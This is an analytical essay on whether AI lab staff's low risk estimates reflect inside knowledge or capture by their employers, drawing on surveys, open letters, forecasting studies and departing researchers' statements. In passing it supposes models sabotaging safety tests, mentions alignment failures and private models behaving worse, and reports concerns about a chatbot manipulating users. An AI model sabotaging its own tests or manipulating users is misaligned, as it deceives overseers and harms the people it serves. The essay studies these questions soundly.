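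In a follow-up reproduced in Financial Express (2026), he said he thinks the risk from present models is low. He is worried about superintelligence arising from AI self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

The two statements are consistent because they concern different systems, but quoting only one can make Hubinger sound alarmed or complacent. They also differ as evidence about capture. Anthropic sells present models, so its employees have the most reason to want to believe that those models are safe. Hubinger's low estimate of their risk matches the company's own risk report, and outsiders should check it against tests by others. The 10% estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and stating it doesn't stop the company from releasing anything now.

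Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that many people saw the post as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic's technology through fear, shortly before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Marketing could explain a claim that the technology is immensely powerful, but it is a poor explanation for admitting that the company has no plan to control it, which is unlikely to appeal to investors.

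Comparing Hubinger's figure directly with the AI Impacts medians also understates his estimate of the risk, because his figure covers only extinction within ten years, while the researchers' estimates include permanent disempowerment and have no deadline. If he gave another 10% to disempowerment without extinction in the same decade and 5% to either outcome after that, his answer to the researchers' question would be 25%.

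Other staff have given risk estimates on camera. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania reported on the project. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

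Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say tended to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but not how many.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, a much larger group of employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter never mentions extinction.

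thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company on 28 July. The last column of the table comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). It gives the number of current staff who had signed an earlier and much more drastic statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

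| Employer | Signed in July 2026 | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Signed the 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4 |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5 (DeepMind only) |

About 4% of the three workforces combined had signed. The total kept rising, and Financial Express reports 1,386 signatures from all companies by September. The percentages are rough, because the LinkedIn figures include people in sales and recruitment who may never have heard of the letter. If a third of Anthropic's staff do research and only they signed, 29% of its researchers signed.

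The share who signed doesn't measure how many are worried, because many worried people sign nothing and some signers had doubts about the idea itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

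Signing was also fairly safe. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who had come to fully share the company's opinions could have signed readily, so a signature is weak evidence about capture. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. This might partly explain why Google's share was the lowest.

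Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July, nearly a quarter, did so anonymously (copy of the list in akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), although at least two of the employers supported the letter. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, but the number suggests that many employees would keep a more critical opinion to themselves.

The 2025 statement was a harder test because it called for something the companies oppose, and only 15 people at the three labs had signed it. The contrast exaggerates the effect of the employers' approval, because the two texts were published nine months apart and the July letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many people could also sincerely support preparing to slow down while opposing a ban.

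Only employees could sign, so outsiders have no matching share, and comparing the labs is more informative. Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's, which fits Coxon's impression that people at Anthropic understand the stakes better. But the difference could also arise because worried people prefer to work at Anthropic, or because staff there followed their chief executive's example.

### How a gap can mislead

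If somebody ran the ideal survey and found lab employees calmer than outsiders, selective hiring could produce the whole gap, even without a strict cut-off like the one in the earlier example. Suppose a lab offers jobs to a hundred safety researchers, half of whom put the risk at 5% and half at 25%. Twenty of the calmer fifty accept, but only five of the more worried fifty do. Those who accept put the risk at 9% on average, and those who decline put it at 17%.

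A survey of new employees on their first morning would find that entire eight-point gap, before the lab could influence them. Researchers would have to repeat the survey to detect capture. If the gap is still that large after three years, the job probably hasn't changed employees' average estimate.

Employees can also be captured when their risk estimates match or exceed outsiders'. Suppose another lab attracts people who put the risk at 30%. Over three years they see no reassuring evidence, but wishful thinking multiplies their odds of catastrophe by 0.41, as it did for the researcher who ended at 8%, and their estimate falls to 15%. AI researchers in general gave a median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey. A company spokesman could truthfully say that his staff's risk estimate is 50% higher than the field's, although every one of them has been captured.

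This is why a remark by Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, doesn't clear the company. International Business Times reports that he wrote "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That doesn't look like a company where success makes people comfortable, but the senior staff may have been the most worried when they arrived and could have lost half their worry since. They may also know more than junior staff, or have less to fear from saying what they think. If Mitchell is right that junior people answer more surveys, a survey of Anthropic would probably understate the concern there.

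### Choosing the outsiders

Answers to the AI Impacts question vary widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version before the event began, gave a median of 50%, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about extinction are not typical, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. An estimate of 15% from a lab's staff would look low compared with the audience's and high compared with the researchers'.

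The general public is also a poor comparison because people use "likely" loosely, and many have never had to choose a number. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). If Hubinger's estimate is not far above 10%, he might have called the event unlikely, and the poll would have counted him among the less worried respondents. That wouldn't necessarily mean the public has thought harder about the risk than he has.

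Field found that most AI researchers know the technology but not the safety arguments. Safety researchers at non-profits know both, but many chose not to work for a lab because they thought the risk was too high. People who turned down a job offer are even more strongly selected for high risk estimates, as the 9% and 17% figures show.

A better comparison group would be people who applied to a lab's safety team and were narrowly rejected. They were not too worried to work there, they probably had similar training to those hired, and many will have gone on to do safety work elsewhere. The lab might still have picked the candidates whose opinions it liked, so the survey should collect risk estimates from both groups before the hiring decision and again every year.

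Suppose the people who got the jobs lowered their risk estimates from 20% to 12% in two years, and those who narrowly missed out lowered theirs from 22% to 20%. The first group's odds fell by 45% and the second group's by 11%. The public evidence that both groups saw should account for the 11% fall, and working at the lab should account for the rest of the first group's fall, a further 38% cut in their odds.

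The remaining effect still combines capture with legitimate updating, and opinion surveys can't separate the two. But outsiders would then know how large a change in risk estimates any secret information has to explain.

### When people shade their answers

People usually consider who will read their risk estimates before making them public. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private. In her interview with Palisade, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

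Outsiders also shade their answers. Someone at a safety charity who has come to think the risk is 3% might not want to tell a surveyor from MIRI, and might worry about what a funder would think. If employees understate their estimates and outsiders overstate theirs, the survey will show a gap even if both groups privately agree. Employees could also overstate their estimates at a lab where it is fashionable to be afraid of AI.

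A survey can measure how much employees' stated risk estimates depend on whether colleagues can see them. It would ask a random half to answer under their own names and the other half anonymously. A large difference would show that people answer differently when colleagues can see, but not which answers they considered more carefully.

Promises of anonymity are not very convincing in a small team, where a job title and an unusual comment may identify the writer. An old survey method doesn't require employees to trust such promises. Each employee privately tosses a coin before answering whether they think the risk is above 10%. If it lands heads, they say yes whatever they think, and if it lands tails, they answer truthfully. A single yes therefore doesn't reveal what the employee thinks. If 70% of a large group say yes, about 50 of those 70 percentage points come from people who tossed heads.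 The other 20 come from the half who tossed tails, which suggests that about 40% of the group think the risk is above 10%.

The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. With only six respondents, as in OpenAI's case in 2021, their randomness would obscure the real answers, so the method suits a whole company better than a single team. It also can't detect capture in people who have convinced themselves of their answer, because a captured employee who tosses tails will sincerely say no.

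## Score both groups' forecasts against what happened

A survey can show that lab staff expect less trouble than outsiders do, but not who is right. Checking both groups' forecasts against known outcomes can settle that. If insiders are calmer because they know more, their forecasts should be more accurate than outsiders'. If they are calmer because they want to be, their errors should favor their employer, with too few failures and too many successes predicted.

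Someone can know a great deal and still be too hopeful, so a scorer has to measure accuracy and lean separately.

### Scoring accuracy and lean

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

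Suppose four people forecast whether outside testers will find a serious flaw in each of ten models within six months. The testers find serious flaws in five of the models.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the five flawed models | Forecast for the other five | Average error | Brier score | Brier score with the average error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no special knowledge | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
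| Well-informed, hopeful insider | 60% | 10% | −15 points | 0.085 | 0.0625 |
| Hopeful insider with no special knowledge | 35% | 35% | −15 points | 0.2725 | 0.25 |
| Alarmed outsider with no special knowledge | 65% | 65% | +15 points | 0.2725 | 0.25 |

The average error measures the lean. A Brier score equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, which for the well-informed insider is 0.0225 + 0.0625 = 0.085. She is biased, but she is still by far the most accurate of the four. A reader who looked only at her Brier score would accept her forecast that about a third of the models have flaws, when half do, while one who looked only at her lean would discard the best forecasts available. It makes sense to believe her about which models are in trouble and add about 15 points to each of her probabilities.

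The hopeful insider and the alarmed outsider in the last two rows have identical Brier scores because squaring an error removes its sign. Anyone testing for capture therefore also has to publish the average signed error.

An average error of 15 points on ten questions could easily be bad luck. If 35% were the right probability for each model, and the questions were independent, five or more flaws would turn up about a quarter of the time. On a hundred independent questions, a miss that large would happen by luck well under 1% of the time. But questions about AI are rarely independent, because one unexpected jump in what models can do may make a whole set of forecasts wrong at once.

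### Analysts who recommend their bank's clients

Economists have run this test on people whose position resembles a lab employee's. When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to organise the sale. The same bank employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. These analysts have often helped examine the company before the sale, so they may know it better than anyone else on Wall Street, but they may also earn much larger bonuses if they help the bank win such business. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal reported an internal Morgan Stanley memo that proposed a firm-wide policy of making no negative comments about clients.

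Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested whether these analysts' forecasts were better informed or more biased. They found 214 buy recommendations for 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, all made within a year of the offering. Analysts at the lead underwriters made 112 of these, and analysts at other firms made 102.

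Over the twelve months after a recommendation, shares recommended by the company's own underwriter did 5.3% worse on average than shares in companies of similar size, while shares recommended by other firms' analysts did 13.1% better. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend a share after its price had fallen, as if to prop it up, while other analysts recommended shares that had been rising. Any extra knowledge the underwriters' analysts had didn't help the investors who followed their advice.

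Michaely and Womack checked whether the explanation was that some banks employ bad analysts. They looked at fourteen banks that had recommended both companies they had underwritten and companies they hadn't. At twelve of them, the recommendations of companies the bank hadn't underwritten did better.

AI researchers could copy this comparison by asking safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to forecast failures in all three companies' models. If each group forecast failures in its rivals' models well but expected too few in its own, neither general ignorance nor general optimism could explain the result. Private information would have the opposite effect, because each group should then forecast best for its own models.

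The comparison would not show why people favour their own company. The banks' analysts may have deliberately shaded their advice, or they may have sincerely overrated companies they had worked with. A bank may also win a client partly because it already rates the company more highly than its competitors do, which is a selection effect. Michaely and Womack described their results to 31 finance professionals, and 23 of the 26 who replied blamed the conflict of interest rather than selection. Ten of the thirteen investment bankers among them agreed, even though this reflected badly on their own industry. That is only a poll of opinions, but an investor doesn't need to know the cause to judge how much to trust a recommendation.

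Investors seem to have trusted underwriters' recommendations less than other firms', but still too much. Shares rose 2.7% around a recommendation from the underwriter and 4.4% around one from another firm, although the difference could be chance. Readers of a lab's safety claims may make the same mistake, since knowing that someone has a conflict of interest doesn't tell them how much to correct for it.

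### Prediction markets inside companies

Share prices are weak evidence of what an employee thinks of a particular project. A closer precedent is the internal prediction market, where only a company's staff can bet. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied such markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes basic materials such as chemicals and paper.

Google let every employee bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as a number of Gmail users or a launch date. Staff traded with play money that bought raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. The markets did well at all three companies studied. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than the official forecaster's, though luck alone could produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

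A Google executive told a company meeting that it had failed for six quarters in a row to fill a senior post, and that staff had bet strongly against this goal throughout. Managers then changed their plans for the job and filled it that quarter. Staff had known something that the official goal did not reflect, and the betting market let them say so without confronting anyone.

Google's staff were still too optimistic. Cowgill and Zitzewitz rated each outcome from +1 (best for the company) to −1 (worst), left out the ambiguous ones, and found that prices for the good outcomes were too high. The optimism was concentrated in bets on whether projects would finish on time, which the staff and their colleagues were responsible for. Bets on product quality and on demand for Google's products showed no significant optimism, and bets on outside news leaned pessimistic.

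Mood also affected the forecasts. When Google's share price rose by 2%, a fairly ordinary movement, the prices of good outcomes went up by three or four percentage points, although the rise gave traders no new information about things like launch dates. The effect disappeared within a couple of days.

People who worked on a project, or were friends with someone who did, tended to bet on its success. They made about 10% of the trades. The paper is inconsistent about whether they lost money on these bets, but being close to the project clearly didn't help them profit. Experienced software engineers at Google's headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. They knew how the company's projects tended to go and usually had no stake in the one they were betting on.

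This suggests that a researcher at the same lab who works on something else may be a better judge of whether a safety technique works than the people who invented it, which is useful to an outsider looking for an opinion. But colleagues don't form their views independently. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the same markets, reports strong correlations between the bets of people who sat within a few feet of each other.

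At Google, the newest employees were the most optimistic, which doesn't fit a simple story of capture in which years at a company make people more hopeful about it. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz think they may not yet have learned that a deadline is a goal rather than a forecast. The optimistic bias also shrank between 2005 and 2007, as people with more trading experience bet against it. Those traders saw every quarter which of their bets had failed. A researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction gets no such feedback, so a forecasting habit that experience would correct in a project manager could last the researcher's whole career.

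At Koch, 57 of the 58 people invited to trade did so, mostly betting on outside matters such as commodity prices and elections, and the markets showed almost no bias. Ford's staff did overrate new car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, when betting on how focus groups would react to them. But the Ford evidence covers only about two weeks of trading, and the abstract of the version Cowgill and Zitzewitz published in 2015 mentions optimism only at Google.

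A lab could run a prediction market on whether its next model will meet a safety target, and publish the results once the model is out. Google left some projects off its market because the details were too confidential to share with the whole company. A lab would have to leave out more, including many of the questions on which inside knowledge is most useful.

### Employees who buy their employer's shares

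Many employees invest in their employer's shares, and the results of scoring those investments against what happened look contradictory. In *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, Benartzi (2001) studied American retirement accounts. Employees put about 10% of the contributions they controlled into their employer's shares where those shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and nearly 40% where they had done best. They seem to have assumed that past success would continue.

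Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, found evidence that ordinary staff know something about their company's prospects. They studied plans that let staff buy company shares at a discount, and ranked companies by how much their staff bought. Over the following year, the stock of the top quarter outperformed that of the bottom quarter by 10%. The link was stronger where investors found it harder to learn about the company. High purchases also went with faster sales growth and a smaller chance that a run of rising profits would end.

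*Do non-executive employees have information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2010), an early set of slides, covers 411 companies between 2002 and 2007, with a discount that was usually 15%. Babenko and Sen read Benartzi's study as showing that retirement contributions reveal nothing about future returns, but noted that it used a single snapshot of 142 companies and didn't adjust the returns for risk. Someone saving for retirement may also think less about next year's results than someone deciding whether to take a discount now.

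They also considered other explanations, such as that owning shares makes people work harder, or that the purchases merely reflect what top managers know. Companies whose staff had bought more shares were also less likely to have to correct their published accounts later. Accountants and salespeople might well notice doubtful figures before investors do.

The slides also show that staff purchases predicted returns about twice as strongly at companies where purchases varied a lot from year to year as at companies where they stayed steady. At the steady companies, the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Habit and loyalty could explain why staff at one company always buy more than staff at another, but they can't easily explain why the same staff suddenly buy less.

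An employee can therefore be both biased and well informed. She may put too much of her savings into the company every year because she likes working there, but put in less in the year she sees something wrong. That drop reflects what she knows, even though her usual level of buying reflects her hopes.

Similarly, outsiders learn little when a lab employee who has always said that things are going well says so again, but if she suddenly becomes more worried than her colleagues, she has probably seen a reason to be. Outsiders would learn less from whether she keeps her shares than from this change, because a share price reflects commercial prospects. Someone who expects a boom followed by a catastrophe could still think the shares are a good investment for the next few years.

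### What lab staff get wrong

Gao suggested looking at what lab staff mispredict. For example, in his experience, typical lab employees often underpredict both how fast AI capabilities will improve and how often alarming alignment failures will occur, which he thought was no coincidence.

Underpredicting failures fits capture well, because a safety researcher who expects few failures can feel better about the company and her own work. Underpredicting progress is harder to interpret. Fast progress is good for a lab's sales and share price, so an employee who had absorbed the company's hopes should expect too much of it. But underpredicting progress could also be comforting, since slower progress would leave more time to make models safe. Capture could therefore explain errors about progress in either direction, so finding one or the other doesn't test whether capture occurred.

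Ordinary caution explains both halves without assuming any motive. People who assume next year will look much like this year will underpredict every kind of surprise. Another participant in the thread replied that plenty of people outside labs also expect too little progress. If outsiders make the same mistake, we don't need insiders' employer to explain it.

Lab staff who want to be reassured should make different errors about good news than staff who are merely cautious. If asked for the probability that a new safety technique will work better than its inventors expected, or that a troublesome behaviour will vanish in the next model, cautious staff should guess too low, as they would for bad surprises, while staff who want reassurance should guess too high. An outsider could learn more from their answers to forty questions, half about good surprises and half about bad ones, than from their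 views on progress in general.

Gao gave no figures, and his examples come from memory. People remember a failure that shocked everyone in the office better than one that everyone feared but that never happened. Outsiders' errors are also easy to overlook, because a critic's prediction that a model will misbehave badly can't be shown wrong unless it has a deadline.

Another commenter suggested a reason why staff might be too easily reassured. Companies like to call a new public model their most aligned to date, and the commenter guessed that staff believe this because the companies' private models behave much worse. If so, the inside information is real, but it lowers the standard by which staff judge the public model.

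Named people on both sides have also been wrong. Leike, an insider, withdrew his alarmed memo. Among outsiders, Bensinger misjudged how worried safety researchers were, and Shlegeris misjudged how soon the information gap would shrink. We know about these errors because each person wrote the forecast down or admitted the mistake. Three cases can't show which group does better, and none came with a list of probabilities to score.

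### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored a larger set of forecasts, from a tournament it ran between June and October 2022 on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Some of the 169 participants were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025.

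Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
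| The score reached on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters, who had no stake in any lab, underestimated it more. The tendency to underestimate progress that Gao noticed among lab staff is therefore at least partly a general one. A critic would need to show that lab staff underestimate progress by more than forecasters with no stake in a lab before blaming their employers.

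The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may have little to do with knowledge. On climate technology the experts were further from the truth. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real cost was $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. These are only a few questions, but an expert who foresaw rapid progress in AI may simply expect rapid progress from anything she works on.

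Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which the Institute could not distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Knowing a subject or having a good forecasting record evidently helps, but individual participants still did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

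The whole group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. An outsider who can't decide between insiders and critics might therefore do better taking the median of both than picking a side. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions but not a bias everybody shares, and nearly everybody in the tournament expected too little progress in AI.

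The Institute's summary compares domain experts, superforecasters and the public, but doesn't divide the results by employer. A domain expert in AI might have worked at a lab, a university or a charity, so these scores can't show whether lab staff were better informed or more biased than other specialists. If the Institute recorded where its participants worked, it could compare scores on the same 38 questions by employer, though a group of 169 probably included few lab staff.

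### Why accuracy now may not settle the argument about catastrophe

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. They split the participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of disaster by 2100. The most accurate participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates than the least accurate. The correlations between accuracy and the long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

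Neither side can use accurate short-term forecasts to show that its estimate of extinction risk is sound. A lab researcher may forecast the next model's test scores well and still be wrong that the risk is low, and a critic who saw in 2022 that AI would improve quickly may still be wrong that it is high.

The result is weaker evidence that forecasting skill doesn't matter for long-range questions. The participants were so alike in accuracy, and the questions so few, that luck could have put many people in the wrong accuracy quarter. The questions may also have been a poor test, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why the rule of assuming no change did so well. Someone who always assumes no change will have an excellent record until something unprecedented happens, and an AI catastrophe would be unprecedented.

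Waiting for the long-range forecasts to resolve won't help much either. A catastrophe might leave nobody to score them, and years without one may barely separate them. Suppose an insider puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% a year and an outsider puts it at 3%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the insider is right as if the outsider is (0.997¹⁰ divided by 0.97¹⁰). A reader who began undecided between them would move only to 57% in the insider's favour, even though the tenfold disagreement would have mattered a great deal during that decade.

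The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will show how well the participants forecast eight years ahead, which is closer to the question people care about. But they will come too late for a regulator who has to decide in 2026 whether to believe a lab's safety team.

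For a quicker test, an insider and an outsider need questions on which they disagree now and which will resolve within a year or so. The insider might give a 5% chance that outside testers will catch one of her company's models sabotaging a safety test before the end of 2027, and the outsider 40%. A catch would be eight times as likely on the outsider's view as on the insider's, and no catch would be about 1.6 times as likely on the insider's view as on the outsider's. The result should change their views about catastrophe only as much as they think the event bears on it, and they should agree beforehand how much that is. If they give nearly the same answer to every question that will resolve soon, scoring can't separate them.

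## Compare what people say after they leave

When scoring forecasts can't separate an insider from a critic, what the insider says after resigning might help show why she changed her mind. Someone who leaves a lab remembers most of what she learned there but no longer has the salary, the colleagues or the daily work. She should stay calm after leaving if evidence made her calmer, but her worry should return if the job did.

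Suppose an outsider thinks that evidence and capture are equally likely to explain why a researcher became less worried. Suppose also that a year after leaving, 80% of people who were persuaded by good evidence are still calm, and so are 40% of captured people, since many keep their shares and friends. If the researcher is still calm after a year, the chance that she had good evidence rises from 50% to 67%. If she is worried again, the chance that she was captured rises from 50% to 75%.

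The test only works on people who grew calmer at a lab and then left. Most of the well-known people who left were already alarmed when they resigned. Their warnings are evidence that people with inside access can become frightened, but weak evidence about whether their calmer colleagues are captured.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to study how fast AI was advancing, and left in April 2024. He said he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", according to the New York Post (2024), which also gives his probability that advanced AI will destroy or severely harm humanity as 70%. That estimate is about the technology, whoever builds it, while his loss of hope is about the managers of one company, whom he had watched for two years. He later recalled that they were good at listening to everyone's concerns and agreeing, and then did nothing.

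That recollection comes from New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees, which the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. According to the newsletter, the eight already knew AI was dangerous when they joined, and what changed was their trust in the companies and their leaders. Some feared losing control of AI, some objected to military work, and Pamela Mishkin, who had led OpenAI's economic research team, worried mostly about a painful transition for workers.

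Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, left in May 2024. Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026) reports that he thought safety had fallen behind shiny products. He went to Anthropic and later became more optimistic about alignment. He can consistently believe that OpenAI behaved badly and that alignment is going better than he feared. But the criticism also suited his new employer, which competes with OpenAI. Someone who moves between labs gives up loyalty to one company but keeps the industry's pay and prestige, so comparing what Leike says before and after leaving can't test his optimism until he leaves Anthropic.

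Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later resigned from there too. In his account, OpenAI focused on the benefits of AI and so wanted to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic focused on the danger but needed to believe that its competitors were evil. Both companies concluded that they should keep building. Because he has left both companies, a rival's salary can't explain his account, although he may have a low opinion of them for other reasons.

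Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and left in 2024, has changed his mind about iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from what goes wrong. He believed in the idea at OpenAI and helped to spread it, but in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him saying that he regrets it because it gave companies licence to be sloppy. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that the approach had been a massive success, and that if scaling much further is now too dangerous, iterative deployment is how people learned it. Brundage could have changed his mind because a bias from working at OpenAI wore off, or because of events, since he mentions deaths that people have tied to AI. He also now runs AVERI, an organisation set up to audit labs, so he has a professional interest in the view that labs are sloppy.

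Some people who leave a lab alarmed do not accuse it. Steven Adler, who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, said he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" (Fortune, 2025). But he blamed competition among the labs, writing that even a lab that wants to be responsible has to speed up when others cut corners to catch up.

### Resignations in 2026

Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026, and CNN (2026) described them as part of one wave of people raising the alarm. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote on 9 February that "the world is in peril". He didn't say why he was leaving, but according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. That is a mild complaint about conduct, and nobody can check it without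 an example. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, concerns that have nothing to do with extinction. It would be a mistake to count either resignation as a vote on p(doom).

Jacob Coxon's case is clearer. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and not on a safety team, first at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic from May 2026. He moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. He resigned on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there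 first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

The next day he explained his finances to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months and that Coxon left after four, so he gave up all of them. Giving them up is good evidence that he is sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. He still has shares in OpenAI, but they don't obviously bias him towards alarm, since he criticised OpenAI too and a general slowdown would probably make them less valuable.

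He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it later would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore based on Anthropic's decision to race at all. A colleague who thinks the race is unavoidable could accept every fact he reports and still reject the charge.

Coxon's fear began before he left. He told New York Magazine that the job had at first felt like any other mathematical research, with the strategy left to other people. Later he considered what the next models would probably be able to do and realised he might be really scared of them. A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year convinced him. He formed this opinion while he had full access and a large unvested stake, which makes it testimony against interest. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed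 with him about the danger while still working at Anthropic. Because Coxon was worried before he left, his case doesn't show that worry returns after people leave.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI at the start of October after three and a half years, mostly criticized the company's conduct. He had led the drafting of its current policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, and had overseen the safety reports for twelve launches. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also told an interviewer that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about its models while it went on training and releasing them. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

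In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that loss of control worries him most but is probably still a little way off. His alarm about extinction seems modest beside Coxon's. Outsiders should take his account of OpenAI's working habits more seriously than his estimate of when the danger will arrive, because he saw those habits every day. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of his criticism correct. He added that Robinson had not arrived with fixed opinions about existential risk, which makes it less likely that Robinson just found what he expected.

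### A leaver who found his own bias

Of them, Shaya Zarkesh comes closest to what the test requires. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. About three months after he quit, he wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he had not realized the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left, even though he already had doubts about the company.

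Zarkesh came to distrust his pessimism about Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic is more responsible than they are, its staff can justify almost anything that keeps it ahead. Zarkesh thinks this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and Sam Altman. He thinks altruistic employees have a personal reason too, because thinking well of the competition makes it harder to be proud of their own work. ITHome's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that he now believes he was too prejudiced against Altman. Coxon had also noticed what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic.

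A survey that asked Zarkesh only for his p(doom) could have missed all of this, because his letter is about who deserves trust. Capture at a lab that talks openly about danger may make its staff too pessimistic about everyone else, while they remain willing to say that AI could kill people.

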